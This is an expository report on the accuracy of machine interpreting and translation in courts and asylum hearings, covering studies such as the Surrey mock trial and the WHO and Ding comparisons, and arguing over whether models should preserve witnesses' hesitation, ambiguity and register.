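The percentages are much weaker evidence than the examples. They come from only thirteen utterances, and the researchers judged the translations against their own, without independent raters. Their individual entries for ChatGPT seem to add up to 24 correct switches, not 22. They also label the "I was conscious" translation acceptable, but their total of four for Microsoft Translator is right only if that translation counts as a failure. The two systems may have had different input, because the paper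 describes giving ChatGPT a written transcript in one passage and playing it the audio in another. The study used 2025 versions of both systems, so newer ones may do better.

The scoring was also lenient by court standards. One speaker said "you were with the defendant" and then "you were in the defendant's car," and ChatGPT merged the two into one phrase. The researchers accepted this because the meaning was the same, but court rules would require an interpreter to keep the repetition.

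### What context and instructions can repair

Context helps when it contains the missing fact. If the Turkish witness has just said that her mother-in-law came into the room, the probability that *o* refers to a woman may rise from 40% to nearly 100%, and the most probable translation will usually be right. A system that translates each sentence separately can't use that clue. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) found that translation training helped models use context better but didn't necessarily weaken their default gender, so they may still favor it as strongly as before when the context gives no clue.

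If the case file is added as context and describes the husband as violent, a system may translate *o* as "he" for that reason. The testimony would then appear to confirm the file even though the witness had not said who hit her, and a real discrepancy could go unnoticed.

Instructions help most when a model can already do something but doesn't do it by default. When Jon and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to translate into Iraqi Arabic instead of just "Arabic," its score on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, rose from 5.9 to 14.6. That is still low, although BLEU can undervalue good dialect translations because dialects have no standard spelling. HaloGuard's developers had the model write down the speaker's register and tone before translating, and told it not to "improve" the text. A reviewer can then check what register the model was aiming for. A prompt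 in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) similarly tells the model not to soften the tone or make it more polite.

Instructions are less reliable for hedges. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 51% to 40%. The models now lowered certainty about as often as they raised it, but that overall balance doesn't help a witness whose own testimony is altered.

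An instruction can't supply a fact that is missing from both the statement and its context. It can only change how the system words its uncertainty. Zahraei and Emami retrained an older translation model, mBART-50, to write "one" when the sex was unknown, and it reached 88% on their test, compared with 35% for GPT-4. But its general translation quality fell slightly, and "One hit me" would be confusing in court. "He or she hit me" is clearer, but it could suggest that the witness didn't know who hit her, when she did know and Turkish didn't require her to specify the attacker's sex.

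Asking a model to list the possible meanings can also mislead. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. The models often missed real alternative meanings and tended to give far-fetched ones when asked to explain the ambiguity. Larger models and those trained to reason did better. In a hearing, a list of implausible alternatives could make a clear answer look evasive.

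A recording sometimes contains information that the transcript lacks. Tone of voice can distinguish a question from a statement, and a pause can show that a speaker abandoned a sentence, so better audio processing might have prevented some of the Iraqi errors. But no recording of *O bana vurdu* would reveal whether a man or a woman hit the speaker. If the rest of the testimony doesn't reveal it either, someone has to ask the witness.

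## How well do machines interpret in simulated hearings?

Machines don't yet interpret well enough to rely on, judging by the one simulated hearing with published results. Researchers at the University of Surrey tested a machine interpreter in a mock trial and found that it lost or distorted a good deal of what people said, especially when it interpreted into English. In tests outside the courtroom, the best systems now beat most human interpreters at interpreting a prepared speech, but do much worse than humans when people talk without a script, as witnesses do.

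### The Surrey moot court

The study is part of a project on machine interpreting in legal proceedings that runs until December 2027, according to the University of Surrey's *The Artificial Court Interpreter*. Braun and Singureanu (2026) presented results in April in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, and the project appears to have published nothing since. They staged hearings about common offences in English and Romanian, with law students and native speakers taking part. The scripts included natural features of speech, legal terms and changes of register. The one they describe lasts about 35 minutes and goes from the opening through examination and cross-examination to the closing speeches. People spoke at 128 words a minute, a comfortable pace for an interpreter.

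The researchers tested a system, which they don't name, on simultaneous interpreting from English into Romanian and consecutive interpreting in both directions. They gave it 400 general legal terms and the proper names, but did not otherwise tune it to the case. They expected the general terms to make little difference.

### How the score works

To measure accuracy, the researchers used the *NTR score*, which Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker (2017), in *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling*, developed for live subtitles in another language. The formula is:

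NTR score = (N − T − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words in the output, T is the total deducted for translation errors, and R is the total deducted for speech-recognition errors. The deduction is 0.25 points for a minor error, 0.5 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. A critical error gives the audience false information that is plausible in context, while a major one usually only loses a piece of information. Subtitles must score at least 98% to be acceptable.

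One sentence from the simultaneous test shows how the deductions add up. The English speaker said that the defendant is "presumed innocent unless and until the evidence satisfies you" that he dishonestly took someone else's property, meaning to deprive the owner of it permanently. In the Romanian version, he was "not guilty than and until the evidence pleases you." Braun and Singureanu found seven errors:

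| What went wrong | Type of error | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A lay listener can no longer reliably recover the presumption of innocence | Critical substitution | 1 |
| The evidence has to please the listener, not satisfy a legal test | Critical substitution | 1 |
| An informal "you" replaces the one addressed to the court | Critical substitution | 1 |
| The word for "property" suggests land | Major substitution | 0.5 |
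| "Unless and until" becomes ungrammatical | Major error of form | 0.5 |
| The verb for "appropriated" has a form that doesn't exist | Minor error of form | 0.25 |
| "Of it" is missing | Minor omission | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | **4.5** |

The Romanian sentence has 31 words, so on its own it would score (31 − 4.5) ÷ 31 × 100, or about 85.5%.

Another rater could reasonably get a different result. The mangled "unless and until" loses points twice, once as bad grammar and once for obscuring the presumption of innocence. The informal "you" loses as many points as the change to the legal test, which seems harsh. If a rater treated the "you" as a major error instead, the total would be 4 and the score about 87.1%.

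The method is more lenient about other things that matter in court. It normally counts the omission of a whole sentence as one major error and deducts half a point. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker defend this with the example of a recipe. A viewer who misses the entire sentence can't cook the wrong dish, but one who gets it with three ingredients missing can. A witness who never hears a question is in a worse position than the viewer who misses the sentence, because everyone else in the room is waiting for an answer.

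Smoothing can also leave the score unchanged. Subtitlers often leave out hesitations to save space, and the method doesn't deduct points for edits that lose no information. In one example from Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, "it's kind of a stepping stone, isn't it, really?" becomes "It's a stepping stone," which they say would count as fully correct in most countries. By that standard, "There were three" might get full marks as a version of "I think there were two, no, three." The Surrey raters did deduct points for style and register, but they didn't report how many hedges or false starts survived.

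### Worst into English

The system did best in simultaneous mode and worst when it interpreted Romanian into English:

| Points deducted per 100 words | Consecutive, into English | Consecutive, into Romanian | Simultaneous, into Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 7.55 | 3.77 | 0.18 |
| Substitutions | 3.54 | 2.86 | 4.19 |
| Additions | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
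| Style and register | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| Total | 12.38 | 8.86 | 6.37 |
| **NTR score** | **87.62%** | **91.14%** | **93.63%** |

Omissions were the main problem with the English output and account for most of the difference. Without them, the deductions would be 4.83, 5.09 and 6.19, and interpreting into English would come out slightly ahead. That lead is partly automatic, since the system can't mistranslate words it has left out.

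In an English-speaking court, the judge and jury hear a Romanian witness's answers interpreted into English, so omissions are most dangerous in that direction.

Human interpreters kept more of a speaker's manner in consecutive mode, but this system was less accurate in it. The cause may be the type of speech rather than the mode. The scored sentence sounds like part of a formal address, while the errors that the researchers list separately are mostly in short questions. If the simultaneous test covered the speeches and the consecutive test covered the questioning, the system may have been less accurate because the exchanges were quick. The table also has no row for recognition errors, so it doesn't show how many words the system lost before it began translating.

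### Questions that disappeared

Braun and Singureanu give several examples of questions that failed to reach the Romanian speaker. "Where had you been earlier that day?" produced no output. "Can you tell the court whether you have children?" came out as the single word "Children."

Some of the output was invented. The system turned "How did you come to be in possession of the bag?" into Romanian that means roughly "Probably will come the in-between-thing, the possession of the bag, me." A question about what the witness did before picking up some clothes became "A kind-of of re-copying of hini." A Romanian speaker would know at once that something had gone wrong, but would need the same system to interpret the complaint.

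A plausible mistake may do more damage than an obvious one. In one example, "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" became "When did you wake up?" A witness would probably answer with a time. That answer would seem evasive to the lawyer, who had asked about the officer's conduct, and neither would have reason to suspect a software error.

All these examples are of interpreting from English into Romanian. They show how a witness could answer the wrong question, but not what was missing from the answers that the system interpreted into English.

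### The human figures

Braun and Singureanu compare their results with two sets of human scores. Professional conference interpreters scored 97.93% to 98.24% in a 2024 study by Rodríguez González that used fast or dense speech. *Interlingual respeakers*, who interpret aloud into speech-recognition software to produce live subtitles, scored 94.4% to 96.3%.

These figures are only a rough guide, because nobody in those studies interpreted the Surrey script or worked in a court. Conference interpreting and respeaking also involve simultaneous work, so comparing their figures with the two consecutive scores makes little sense.

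The slides attribute the respeaking figures to Davitti and Sandrelli (2020), *Embracing the Complexity*, but neither number appears in that paper's results. They may come from later work in the same research project. Davitti and Sandrelli tested postgraduate students who had taken an eight-hour course. The students averaged 93.07% on one speech and 91.07% on a faster one, and none reached 98%. The Surrey system's 93.63% is close to the average for beginners at a difficult task, and well below the professional interpreters' scores.

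The most useful comparison would be with qualified court interpreters working from the same script. The Surrey project is designed to include human interpreters, with and without software, but the published figures cover only the machine. Court interpreters may well score lower than the conference professionals, given the modest marks that assessors gave the interpreters in the live Sydney trials.

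### Scripted speeches and unscripted talk

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of people and machines. Five commercial systems and 26 human interpreters (14 professionals and 12 advanced students) interpreted the same two English recordings into Chinese in simultaneous mode. The recordings were a prepared speech on AI by the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Ding split each recording into two parts, and two expert raters counted errors of meaning, with five minor errors equal to one major error.

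The best system outperformed 22 and 21 of the 26 people on the two parts of the prepared speech, but only 3 and 10 on the two parts of the interview. The professionals averaged 7.94 and 9.14 errors on the interview parts, while the best machine score on each was 14.4. Two of the five systems did worse than every human on all four parts.

People and machines also made different kinds of mistakes. In the first part of the interview, the three best systems averaged 11 major errors of meaning and almost no major omissions. The four people whose overall scores were closest to the systems' averaged 5.75 major errors of meaning and 5.5 major omissions. Ding points out that an error of meaning, unlike an omission, can give the listener wrong information with no sign that it is wrong.

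Some of the distortions would be alarming in a hearing. When Amodei mentioned "engineering leads" at the company, one system's recogniser transcribed "leads" as "leaks." The Chinese output then described a leak of engineering information and included a question about who was responsible. Another system combined one speaker's "thank you for having me" with the other's reply, "Not at all," into thanks for not making the speaker attend in person. None of the five systems marked changes of speaker in its output, although a court has to know who said what.

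Better speech recognition would fix only some of this. In one part of the prepared speech, Ding traced four of five major errors to recognition for the system that did best on that speech. In the interview, recognition caused only 18.2% of that system's major errors. Four of the five systems took "march" in "that march has just been constant" to mean the month, even though "march" was the right word.

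This comparison may explain why the Surrey system did better in simultaneous mode, if that test used the more formal parts of the script. It doesn't explain the Surrey system's omissions, since Ding's systems rarely left anything out. Ding's systems interpreted continuous recordings, while the Surrey system had to handle separate turns in two languages and may have failed to detect some short turns or to switch languages in time.

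Ding used only one speaker for each type of speech, so the gap could partly reflect differences between Sunak and Amodei. Ding also judged the quality of the Chinese separately from its meaning, and counted hesitation as a fault in quality. One system kept most of the repetition in "I think, I think, you know, we probably, probably agreed" from Amodei's interview, but Ding preferred a smoother version. A court would want something closer to the system's version. Most of the systems carried over more disfluency in the interview than in the speech, which suggests that some commercial products keep at least part of it.

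### Self-corrections and rebukes

In June 2025, Korybski, Figiel and colleagues ran two commercial systems alongside human interpreters at a mock conference in Warsaw (*Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, 2026). In samples totalling 2,073 words, interpreters accredited by the European Union made 11 errors, students made 27, and the two systems made 53 and 51.

At one point the lecturer began a quotation with "America is...", said "sorry," and started again with "The Pacific is our ocean." One system reduced this to the Polish word for "one." The other produced Polish that means "America is sorry. Please circumnavigate the Pacific, it is our ocean." The professional interpreters left out the false start and gave the finished quotation, which the researchers praise as effective editing. That works at a conference, but a court interpreter would have to keep a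 witness's self-correction, so neither the interpreters nor the systems produced what a court needs.

A Greek comparison came out the other way on the number of errors. Ioannidis (2026), in *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output*, compared the official Greek interpreting of three speeches in the European Parliament with translations by DeepL, a commercial translation program. The human version had 49 errors and DeepL's had 28:

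| Type of error | Human | DeepL |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 31 | 0 |
| Mistranslations and shifts in meaning | 8 | 10 |
| Terminology | 2 | 5 |
| Cohesion and coherence | 7 | 2 |
| Pragmatic | 0 | 11 |

Pragmatic errors concern what a speaker is doing with the words, such as criticising someone or making an appeal. DeepL weakened some criticism. When a speaker said that the European Commission "failed to take" decisive action, DeepL's Greek translation meant only that the Commission did not take it. If an asylum applicant said that the police failed to help, the same change would remove some of the blame.

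The human interpreter's score of zero is partly a result of the scoring method. The interpreter thanked the Commission "for being here at least," which made explicit a criticism of the absent Council that the speaker had only implied. Ioannidis counted such changes as good strategy rather than pragmatic errors, but court rules forbid interpreters to strengthen a remark.

DeepL also had an easier task, because it translated automatic transcripts of the finished speeches and did not have to keep up with a speaker. One person marked all the errors, and the sample was only about 17 minutes of speech. The result shows that text translation can be more complete than live human interpreting, but it does not show that a machine interpreting live would make fewer errors in a hearing.

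Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, uses the term "accuracy illusion" for systems that seem accurate on paper but fail to support a real conversation. The term fits the Surrey results fairly well, since a court might consider 91% a decent score until the system failed to deliver a question and left a witness waiting.

### Six languages at the World Health Organization

The lowest scores come from the World Health Organization (WHO), which tested the commercial system Wordly on speeches from its 2024 assembly. WHO's interpreters and translators, with help from two interpreting teachers, divided each interpretation into segments of one or two sentences and gave each segment 1, 0.5 or 0 points. WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) gives an average of 46%, with a range from 5% to 83%. Only one of 90 interpretations reached the 75% pass mark. The Surrey slides describe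 these as 90 segments, but WHO was counting interpretations of whole speeches.

Some small errors changed the meaning substantially. A speaker said in Arabic that maternal mortality had fallen "by about 70%," and the French and Russian versions said it had fallen "to about 70%." Delays sometimes exceeded 32 seconds, while a human interpreter's delay is usually five seconds at most, and the system sometimes left out a speaker's last sentences. It also had trouble identifying the language being spoken, which could be a serious weakness in a hearing where people take turns in two languages.

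The 46% can't be compared with the Surrey scores. WHO scored whole segments instead of deducting points for errors per word, and it deliberately chose speeches with difficult accents, names and figures. Half were very fast. The graders also didn't score human interpreters on the same speeches, and many graders worked in the profession that the software might replace. But the individual errors are serious enough to make WHO's caution reasonable. In January 2026, WHO (2026) still barred AI interpreting tools from meetings with outside participants unless its language staff had tested and approved them.

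### Which systems were these?

| Study | System | Date of the test or results |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Wordly | Report from 2025 |
| Korybski and colleagues | Two unnamed commercial services | Tested June 2025 |
| Ioannidis | DeepL, using automatic transcripts | Speeches from November 2025 |
| Ding | Tencent, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao | Tested February 2026 |
| Braun and Singureanu | One unnamed system | Presented April 2026 |

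None of these studies tested the latest general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Ding considered real-time speech services from OpenAI and Google but excluded them because the study's criteria favoured finished public products over tools for developers. No published test appears to have used a newer model in a simulated hearing. Newer systems may do considerably better, particularly at using context. Because the Surrey system has no published name or version, outsiders can't repeat the test on its successor to measure any improvement.

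Public agencies may buy translation tools without seeing any test results. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit in September 2025 to an American emergency call centre that had begun translating text messages automatically. The supplier advertised its use of Microsoft's Azure service, and the tool supposedly handled 55 languages. The case study gives no error rate, and the tool translated text rather than speech.

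Two visitors who work with immigrant victims of crime tried the tool in Arabic and Nepali, and both had difficulty. It was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data. The tool also didn't notify people texting for help that software was translating their messages.

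## Should a model preserve hesitation, ambiguity and register?

A model should preserve hesitation, ambiguity and register in testimony, as far as the target language allows. Someone who has to decide whether to believe a witness needs to know how the witness put things. The case is weaker for words that aren't evidence, such as a judge's explanation of the procedure. There is also a serious argument that keeping every "uh" hurts the people it is meant to protect.

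### Whose job it is to weigh the answer

An interpreter should preserve a witness's doubt so that the jury can decide whether it matters. If the witness says "I think there were three" and the interpreter says "There were three," the jury doesn't learn that the witness was unsure.

Interpreters can make such decisions for good reasons. Ng's *Garment, or upper-garment?* describes a rape trial in Hong Kong in which the defendant claimed that the complainant had consented. He said in Cantonese that she had pulled his *saam1* while he stood on the ladder of her bunk bed, and that he took this as an invitation. *Saam1* can mean clothing in general or something worn on the upper body, and his phrasing suggested the second meaning. But he and the complainant had both testified that he was wearing only shorts, so he had contradicted himself if he meant a shirt.

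The interpreter translated *saam1* as "garment." Ng thinks the interpreter chose the word to fit the earlier evidence, and that this in effect removed a possible contradiction. People normally resolve ambiguous words by assuming that the speaker is consistent, but here the jury had to decide whether the speaker was. However, "garment" is nearly as vague as *saam1*, so it arguably kept the ambiguity better than "shirt" would have.

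The prosecutor, who spoke Cantonese, let the answer pass. He then got the defendant to confirm in cross-examination that he had worn nothing on his upper body, and accused him of making up the pulling. The judge spoke only English and could not have spotted the problem. In many asylum interviews only the interpreter knows both languages, so nobody else can challenge a choice like this.

A language model given the earlier testimony as context would probably favor translations that agree with it, and so remove contradictions, including those of a witness who was lying.

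The interpreter in the Hong Kong trial could have asked the defendant what he meant. Asking is sometimes clearly right. Ng cites a police interview in which an alleged rape victim was not specific, and a Polish interpreter wrongly took her to be describing oral penetration. One question would have prevented the error. In the Hong Kong trial, though, a question might have helped one side. Ng suggests that the prosecutor kept quiet at first because a challenge would have let the defence lawyer clear the matter up. This gives interpreters a reason to ask only when the target language has no equally vague wording.

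Preserving hesitation, ambiguity and register also treats witnesses alike, since nobody tidies the answers of a witness who speaks the court's language. This argument is weaker than it looks because listeners may misread features carried over from another language, such as *señor* translated as "sir."

### The case for tidying

An adjudicator who gets lost in a rambling answer may get the facts wrong, but can ask another question. If the model cleans up the answer and alters its meaning, the adjudicator will find it easier to follow and have no reason to ask.

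A better argument against preserving hesitation and low register is that they trigger prejudice. Mock jurors thought less of witnesses who hedged, even when the facts were the same. On this view, an interpreter who reproduces a poor man's halting speech passes on a disadvantage that has nothing to do with whether he is telling the truth.

Some interpreters already seem to act on this view. Gill, Rotter and colleagues (2016) observed 390 appeals and reported in *Linguistic incomprehension in British asylum appeal hearings* that interpreters often made appellants sound more courteous. One interpreter turned "yes" into "that is correct, mam," which may have made the judge less likely to take offence.

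But politeness can also lead interpreters to leave out evidence. Gill and colleagues cite research by Baillot and others on asylum claims involving rape, which found that some interpreters deliberately avoided the word "rape" because they found it too aggressive. They used phrases such as "my honour is tainted" instead, even where the applicant may have said "rape." A judge could think that phrase referred to an insult.

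Smoothing would also help any interpreted witness, including a wavering prosecution witness, and would give interpreted witnesses an advantage over hesitant witnesses who testify in English. A model that smoothed only for people who deserved the help would have to decide who they were. Not smoothing, however, leaves the prejudice against hesitant speakers in place, and a detailed warning to mock jurors about speech style did not remove it.

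A pause can also mean different things in different cultures, so one listener may hear care or respect where another hears evasion. Deleting an "uh" from the English does little to prevent such misreadings, because everyone in the room heard the silence. The adjudicator lacks an explanation of the pause, and the main question is who should give one.

Finally, some of the hesitation may come from the interpreter. In the Hong Kong trial, the interpreter said in English that the complainant had pulled "the um (.) garment at my eh waist area," where the dot marks a short pause. The defendant had hesitated before "waist," but not before the word for the garment. The interpreter added the "um," probably because she was deciding what to call the garment.

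Software can have the same problem. Even Kim's add-on for restoring fillers sometimes inserted ones that nobody had said. An invented "uh" before "three" makes a confident witness sound doubtful, which is as bad as making a doubtful witness sound confident. This justifies removing hesitation that the software added, but not the witness's own. When the software can't distinguish the two, the only way to find out is to check the recording.

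### The same job in different words

Many interpreting scholars favour pragmatic equivalence rather than simply copying a feature of speech or cleaning it up. Hale, for example, advises replacing a sarcastic English tag with *Así que*. The Mandarin interpreters in Yi's experiment also mostly favoured pragmatic equivalence.

Mandarin particles are a good test of it because English has nothing to copy. Suppose a lawyer asks when a man left, and the witness answers *Tā jiǔ diǎn zǒu de ba*. Without the final *ba*, this means "He left at nine." With it, the witness is supposing that he left at nine. An interpreter who leaves out *ba* turns a guess into a fact. One who tries to reproduce its function has several options:

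- "He left at nine, I suppose."
- "He probably left at nine."
- "He must have left at nine."

All of these are defensible, but they express different degrees of certainty. "I suppose" sounds a little reluctant, while "must have" suggests that the witness has worked it out. *Ba* alone doesn't settle which is right. With a different intonation, the same sentence can mean "He left at nine, didn't he?", which makes the witness seem to want the lawyer to supply the answer.

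Equivalence therefore seems to be the right aim, but it leaves the interpreter a lot of discretion. Adding words to make up for a lost feature can also make it unclear who is speaking. *Pragmatic clues to inference in asylum interpreting*, which analyses a simulated asylum interview in Italy, reports that some of the interpreter's additions had this effect, although they restored a sense of intimacy.

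Reproducing the effect of *ba* on the claim is much safer than reproducing its effect on the listener. A second linguist can check whether the English, like the Mandarin, is weaker than a flat statement. To reproduce the effect on the listener, the interpreter has to predict how far a Mandarin-speaking judge would have believed the witness, then pick English that produces the same degree of belief. A model trained to do that would be managing the witness's credibility.

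When no English wording adequately conveys what a witness said, the interpreter can tell the court. In *When linguistic and cultural differences are not disclosed in court interpreting*, Lee studied Korean interpreters in Australian courts and argued that without such explanations, the court may not get a witness's evidence accurately or in full. *Interpreting Inexplicit Language during Courtroom Examination* describes a related difficulty, in which Korean witnesses left things unsaid and interpreters lacked the context to fill the gaps.

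But an interpreter can't stop the hearing for every particle. Ng notes that courts often refuse to let interpreters see the case file, so they may not know which doubts matter. Software might have an advantage, since it could record each such choice beside the transcript without interrupting the hearing.

### Should the interpreter take the applicant's side?

Some asylum scholars want interpreters to do much more than point out a difficult word. Barsky (1993), in *The Interpreter and the Canadian Convention Refugee Hearing*, examined hearings from 1987, when officials in Ottawa decided claims from a transcript without seeing the claimant. He argued that word-for-word translation fails people whose persecution also shows in silence, scars and tears, and he wanted interpreters to be free to explain what officials might misunderstand. Members of some Ghanaian groups, for example, use "brother"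 for a fellow member of their tribe. An official who didn't know this could easily think a claimant had contradicted himself about his family.

In one transcript, a Sri Lankan man testified that his father-in-law had been "more or less killed." The official asked what that meant, and the interpreter answered, "They killed him." The official then asked the claimant whether this was correct. The claimant said yes and described how the attackers had stabbed and beaten his father-in-law and set him on fire.

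This is close to the best kind of intervention, because the interpreter spoke openly and the claimant could disagree. But agreement from someone in a claimant's position doesn't prove much. A little earlier, the same claimant had said that militia members damaged a house, the interpreter had suggested that he meant they destroyed it, and he had agreed to that too. In another of Barsky's hearings, an official told a Pakistani claimant, "Yes I have said everything, you should say," and he replied, "Yes. Yes."

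In *Macro social theory, linguistic ethnography and interpreting research*, Inghilleri criticises the idea that interpreters should simply become better mimics. Interpreters belong to the same social and political world as everyone else in the room, and she doubts that their conduct can be separated from that world. In a later book, she argues that the profession's narrow notion of neutrality doesn't reflect the conditions in which asylum interpreters work.

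Courts still have good reasons to insist on neutrality. The British case *Mohamed* (2011) concerned whether a court interpreter could give evidence about the language an appellant spoke. According to EIN, an immigration-law information service, the Upper Tribunal held that interpreters are there mainly to help people communicate and must not become advocates for the asylum seeker. If they do, the other side has less reason to trust the translation.

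An interpreter can use the freedom to help an applicant to harm them instead. After one hearing, Gill and colleagues saw an interpreter hurry over to the Home Office's representative to say that the appellant was lying about being Iranian and was really Iraqi. In 6.7% of the interpreted hearings they surveyed, the interpreter overstepped the role, for example by giving the judge an opinion. An asylum adjudicator told Inghilleri that some Eastern European interpreters had sat far from Roma appellants, and that she saw them as the "predator" the appellants faced at home. She may have been wrong about some of them, since she was judging by where they sat, but an appellant with a hostile interpreter is unlikely to want that interpreter to have a wider role.

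Barsky recognised these dangers, noting that applicants may suspect an interpreter from their own country of informing its government, while officials may suspect the interpreter of colluding with the applicant. He also reported that 40% of the 370 interpreters who took the Canadian refugee board's test in 1991 failed it, and interpreters who can't translate reliably are a poor choice to explain an applicant's culture.

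Inghilleri could reply that a hostile interpreter already has this power, whatever the code of conduct says. That is true, and it suggests that openness protects applicants better than a promise of neutrality does. Anyone can object if an interpreter explains something aloud, says that the explanation is their own and repeats it in the applicant's language.

The case for advocacy is weaker still when the interpreter is a model. Barsky's interpreters sometimes knew the country firsthand. A model's account of how Ghanaians talk about family would be a generalisation from text. It could sound just as confident when wrong, and a lawyer couldn't cross-examine the model about the basis for it. A model could reasonably point out that a word has a wider meaning, but evidence about how people in a region grieve or measure time should come from an expert whom both sides can question.

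### Who is speaking, and to whom

Preserving hesitation, ambiguity and register matters most in testimony, including the lawyer's questions. If a model simplifies a hard question, even in a way that seems considerate, the record will contain the hard question alongside an answer to an easier one. If a question is unfair or confusing, another lawyer can object and the judge can have it rephrased.

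A judge's explanation to a frightened applicant is different from testimony, because nobody will use it to decide whether the judge is honest. In the hearings Barsky studied, the official opened with a long, formal speech, telling claimants that he or she had no power to decide their case and asking them to keep events in order, be precise about dates and spell every name. A claimant would be better off with a plain version of this speech than with one that preserved the officialese and every "uh."

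A model that simplifies legal language still has to keep the legal content. In one hearing, a claimant's lawyer stopped an interpreter who had left "well-founded" out of a question about a "well-founded fear of persecution." The omitted phrase is part of the legal definition of a refugee, but a model asked to simplify could easily treat it as padding. It would be safer for judges to speak plainly in the first place, since they know which words matter. When an official asks someone to consent to a search or give up a right, the exact wording matters as much as it does in testimony.

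A smooth translation does less harm when an applicant is only using it to follow what others are saying. Gill and colleagues describe "black outs," in which the interpreter stopped interpreting and the appellant couldn't follow the lawyers' arguments. This was worst for appellants without a lawyer, who were expected to answer those arguments themselves. Even a rough translation on a screen would have helped them, if they knew it was rough.

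An interpreter has the most room to help when an applicant meets their own lawyer. Killman (2020) argues in *Interpreting for asylum seekers and their attorneys* that an interpreter who stays detached in these meetings may work against the goals the lawyer and client share. Practitioners disagree. One solicitor told Inghilleri that an interpreter is the client's "mouthpiece" and shouldn't comment on what happens in the client's country. Another valued an interpreter who noticed when a client had left out something that seemed too obvious to mention, and who suggested what to ask next.

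The second solicitor has the stronger argument, at least for a private meeting. The lawyer is on the client's side, has time to ask again, and can check the interpreter's suggestion with the client. A model could usefully list the possible meanings of an answer in such a meeting, though the same list might make a witness look evasive in court.

But these meetings often produce a written statement, which goes into the file as the notes of a screening interview do. *First Encounters* (Barsky, 2012) starts from the hypothesis that most of the damage happens when a claimant or defendant first meets the authorities, before any hearing. The wording matters if an official can later hold it against the speaker, however relaxed the conversation was.

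### Is a machine better than no interpreter?

Newton Emerson (2026) argued in an *Irish Times* column that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. A hospital is a hard test in some ways, but a doctor and patient want the same thing. The doctor can also examine the patient, whereas an asylum officer often has only the applicant's words to rely on.

People who say a machine is better than nothing also assume that no human interpreter would be available. Murphy (2026), in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*, reported that Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, so a machine there would replace people. Mission Local reported that American immigration courts also still provide interpreters.

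The gap is more of a problem at U.S. asylum interviews, where applicants have to bring their own interpreter. A petition published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) asked the government to reverse that rule. In Fronteras Desk's *Asylum seekers must now provide their own interpreters. Advocates say that's impossible*, Ariel Koren of Respond Crisis Translation pointed out that the notice telling people to bring an interpreter is in English, so some may not know they need one.

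The usual alternative to a machine is a person of uncertain ability. Gill and colleagues saw a judge ask a relative with no relevant credentials to interpret at an appeal. A source told Capital & Main that interpreters in American asylum offices and immigration courts commonly claim to know languages they don't. A good machine may well interpret better than some of these people.

When no human interpreter is available, a machine is clearly better than nothing for practical matters. A detainee can use it to ask for a doctor, find out the date of a hearing or say that they need an interpreter. People usually notice mistakes in such conversations quickly and can correct them.

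Deciding whether to use a machine is harder for testimony, because a judge who knows that nobody can interpret can postpone the hearing, whereas a hearing goes ahead if a machine interprets badly but fluently. Suppose a human interpreter makes ten serious errors and people in the room notice six, so four stay in the record. Suppose a machine makes only six, but its English is so smooth that people notice just one, so five stay in the record. In this invented example, the machine makes fewer errors but leaves more of them in the record, which is why a court can't decide whether to use a machine from its error rate alone.

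A human interpreter can also help in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. Gill and colleagues describe Aafa, a Dari-speaking appellant with fairly good English. He kept a Farsi interpreter he couldn't understand very well, partly because waiting for the interpretation gave him time to think. A model that interprets quickly might not give appellants that time.

Postponing a hearing also does harm, especially to someone who would have to wait in detention. People in that position should be able to choose a machine interpreter, though the choice means little if they can't judge its English. Agreeing to it shouldn't take away their right to complain later.

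The best protection is a recording of what the person said. Ireland's courts have been testing software that transcribes hearings but doesn't translate them. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), testers found 585 word errors in more than 30,000 words. Even with so few errors, the Courts Service tells users to check the output against the audio before relying on it. Any English speaker can check a transcript of English speech, but checking an interpreted hearing takes someone who knows both languages, and a court that uses a machine to save money may not want to pay that person.

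An adjudicator shouldn't treat a contradiction in machine-interpreted testimony as a sign of dishonesty unless someone has checked the original, because the contradiction may have come from the software rather than the applicant.

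## How could faithful behaviour be specified?

Court interpreters work under written rules that cover most of what a court would want from software. But the rules rely on trained interpreters to know that a "complete" interpretation includes swear words and that they should tell the judge when they are unsure of a word. A specification for a model has to state such things explicitly, so that the model can follow them and an auditor can check the recording to see whether it did.

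### What the interpreters' codes settle

The Federal Court of Australia's code of conduct for interpreters gives a fairly precise definition of accurate interpreting: "the optimal and complete transfer of the meaning," without omission or distortion. This includes anything the interpreter might find offensive. If a rendition could be wrong or incomplete, or needs explaining because the original was ambiguous or unclear, the interpreter must tell the court immediately. Interpreters may not otherwise assist a witness, "including by way of elaboration."

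The Federal Court of Australia has also adopted most of the country's Recommended National Standards. Under its version, judges should tell interpreters to alert the court if they misheard something, can't interpret it for any reason, can't keep up, need to correct an error, or need a break. Software could follow all of these instructions except perhaps the last. The machine interpreter in the Surrey mock trial produced nothing for one question. A human interpreter who did the same without alerting the court would have breached the code.

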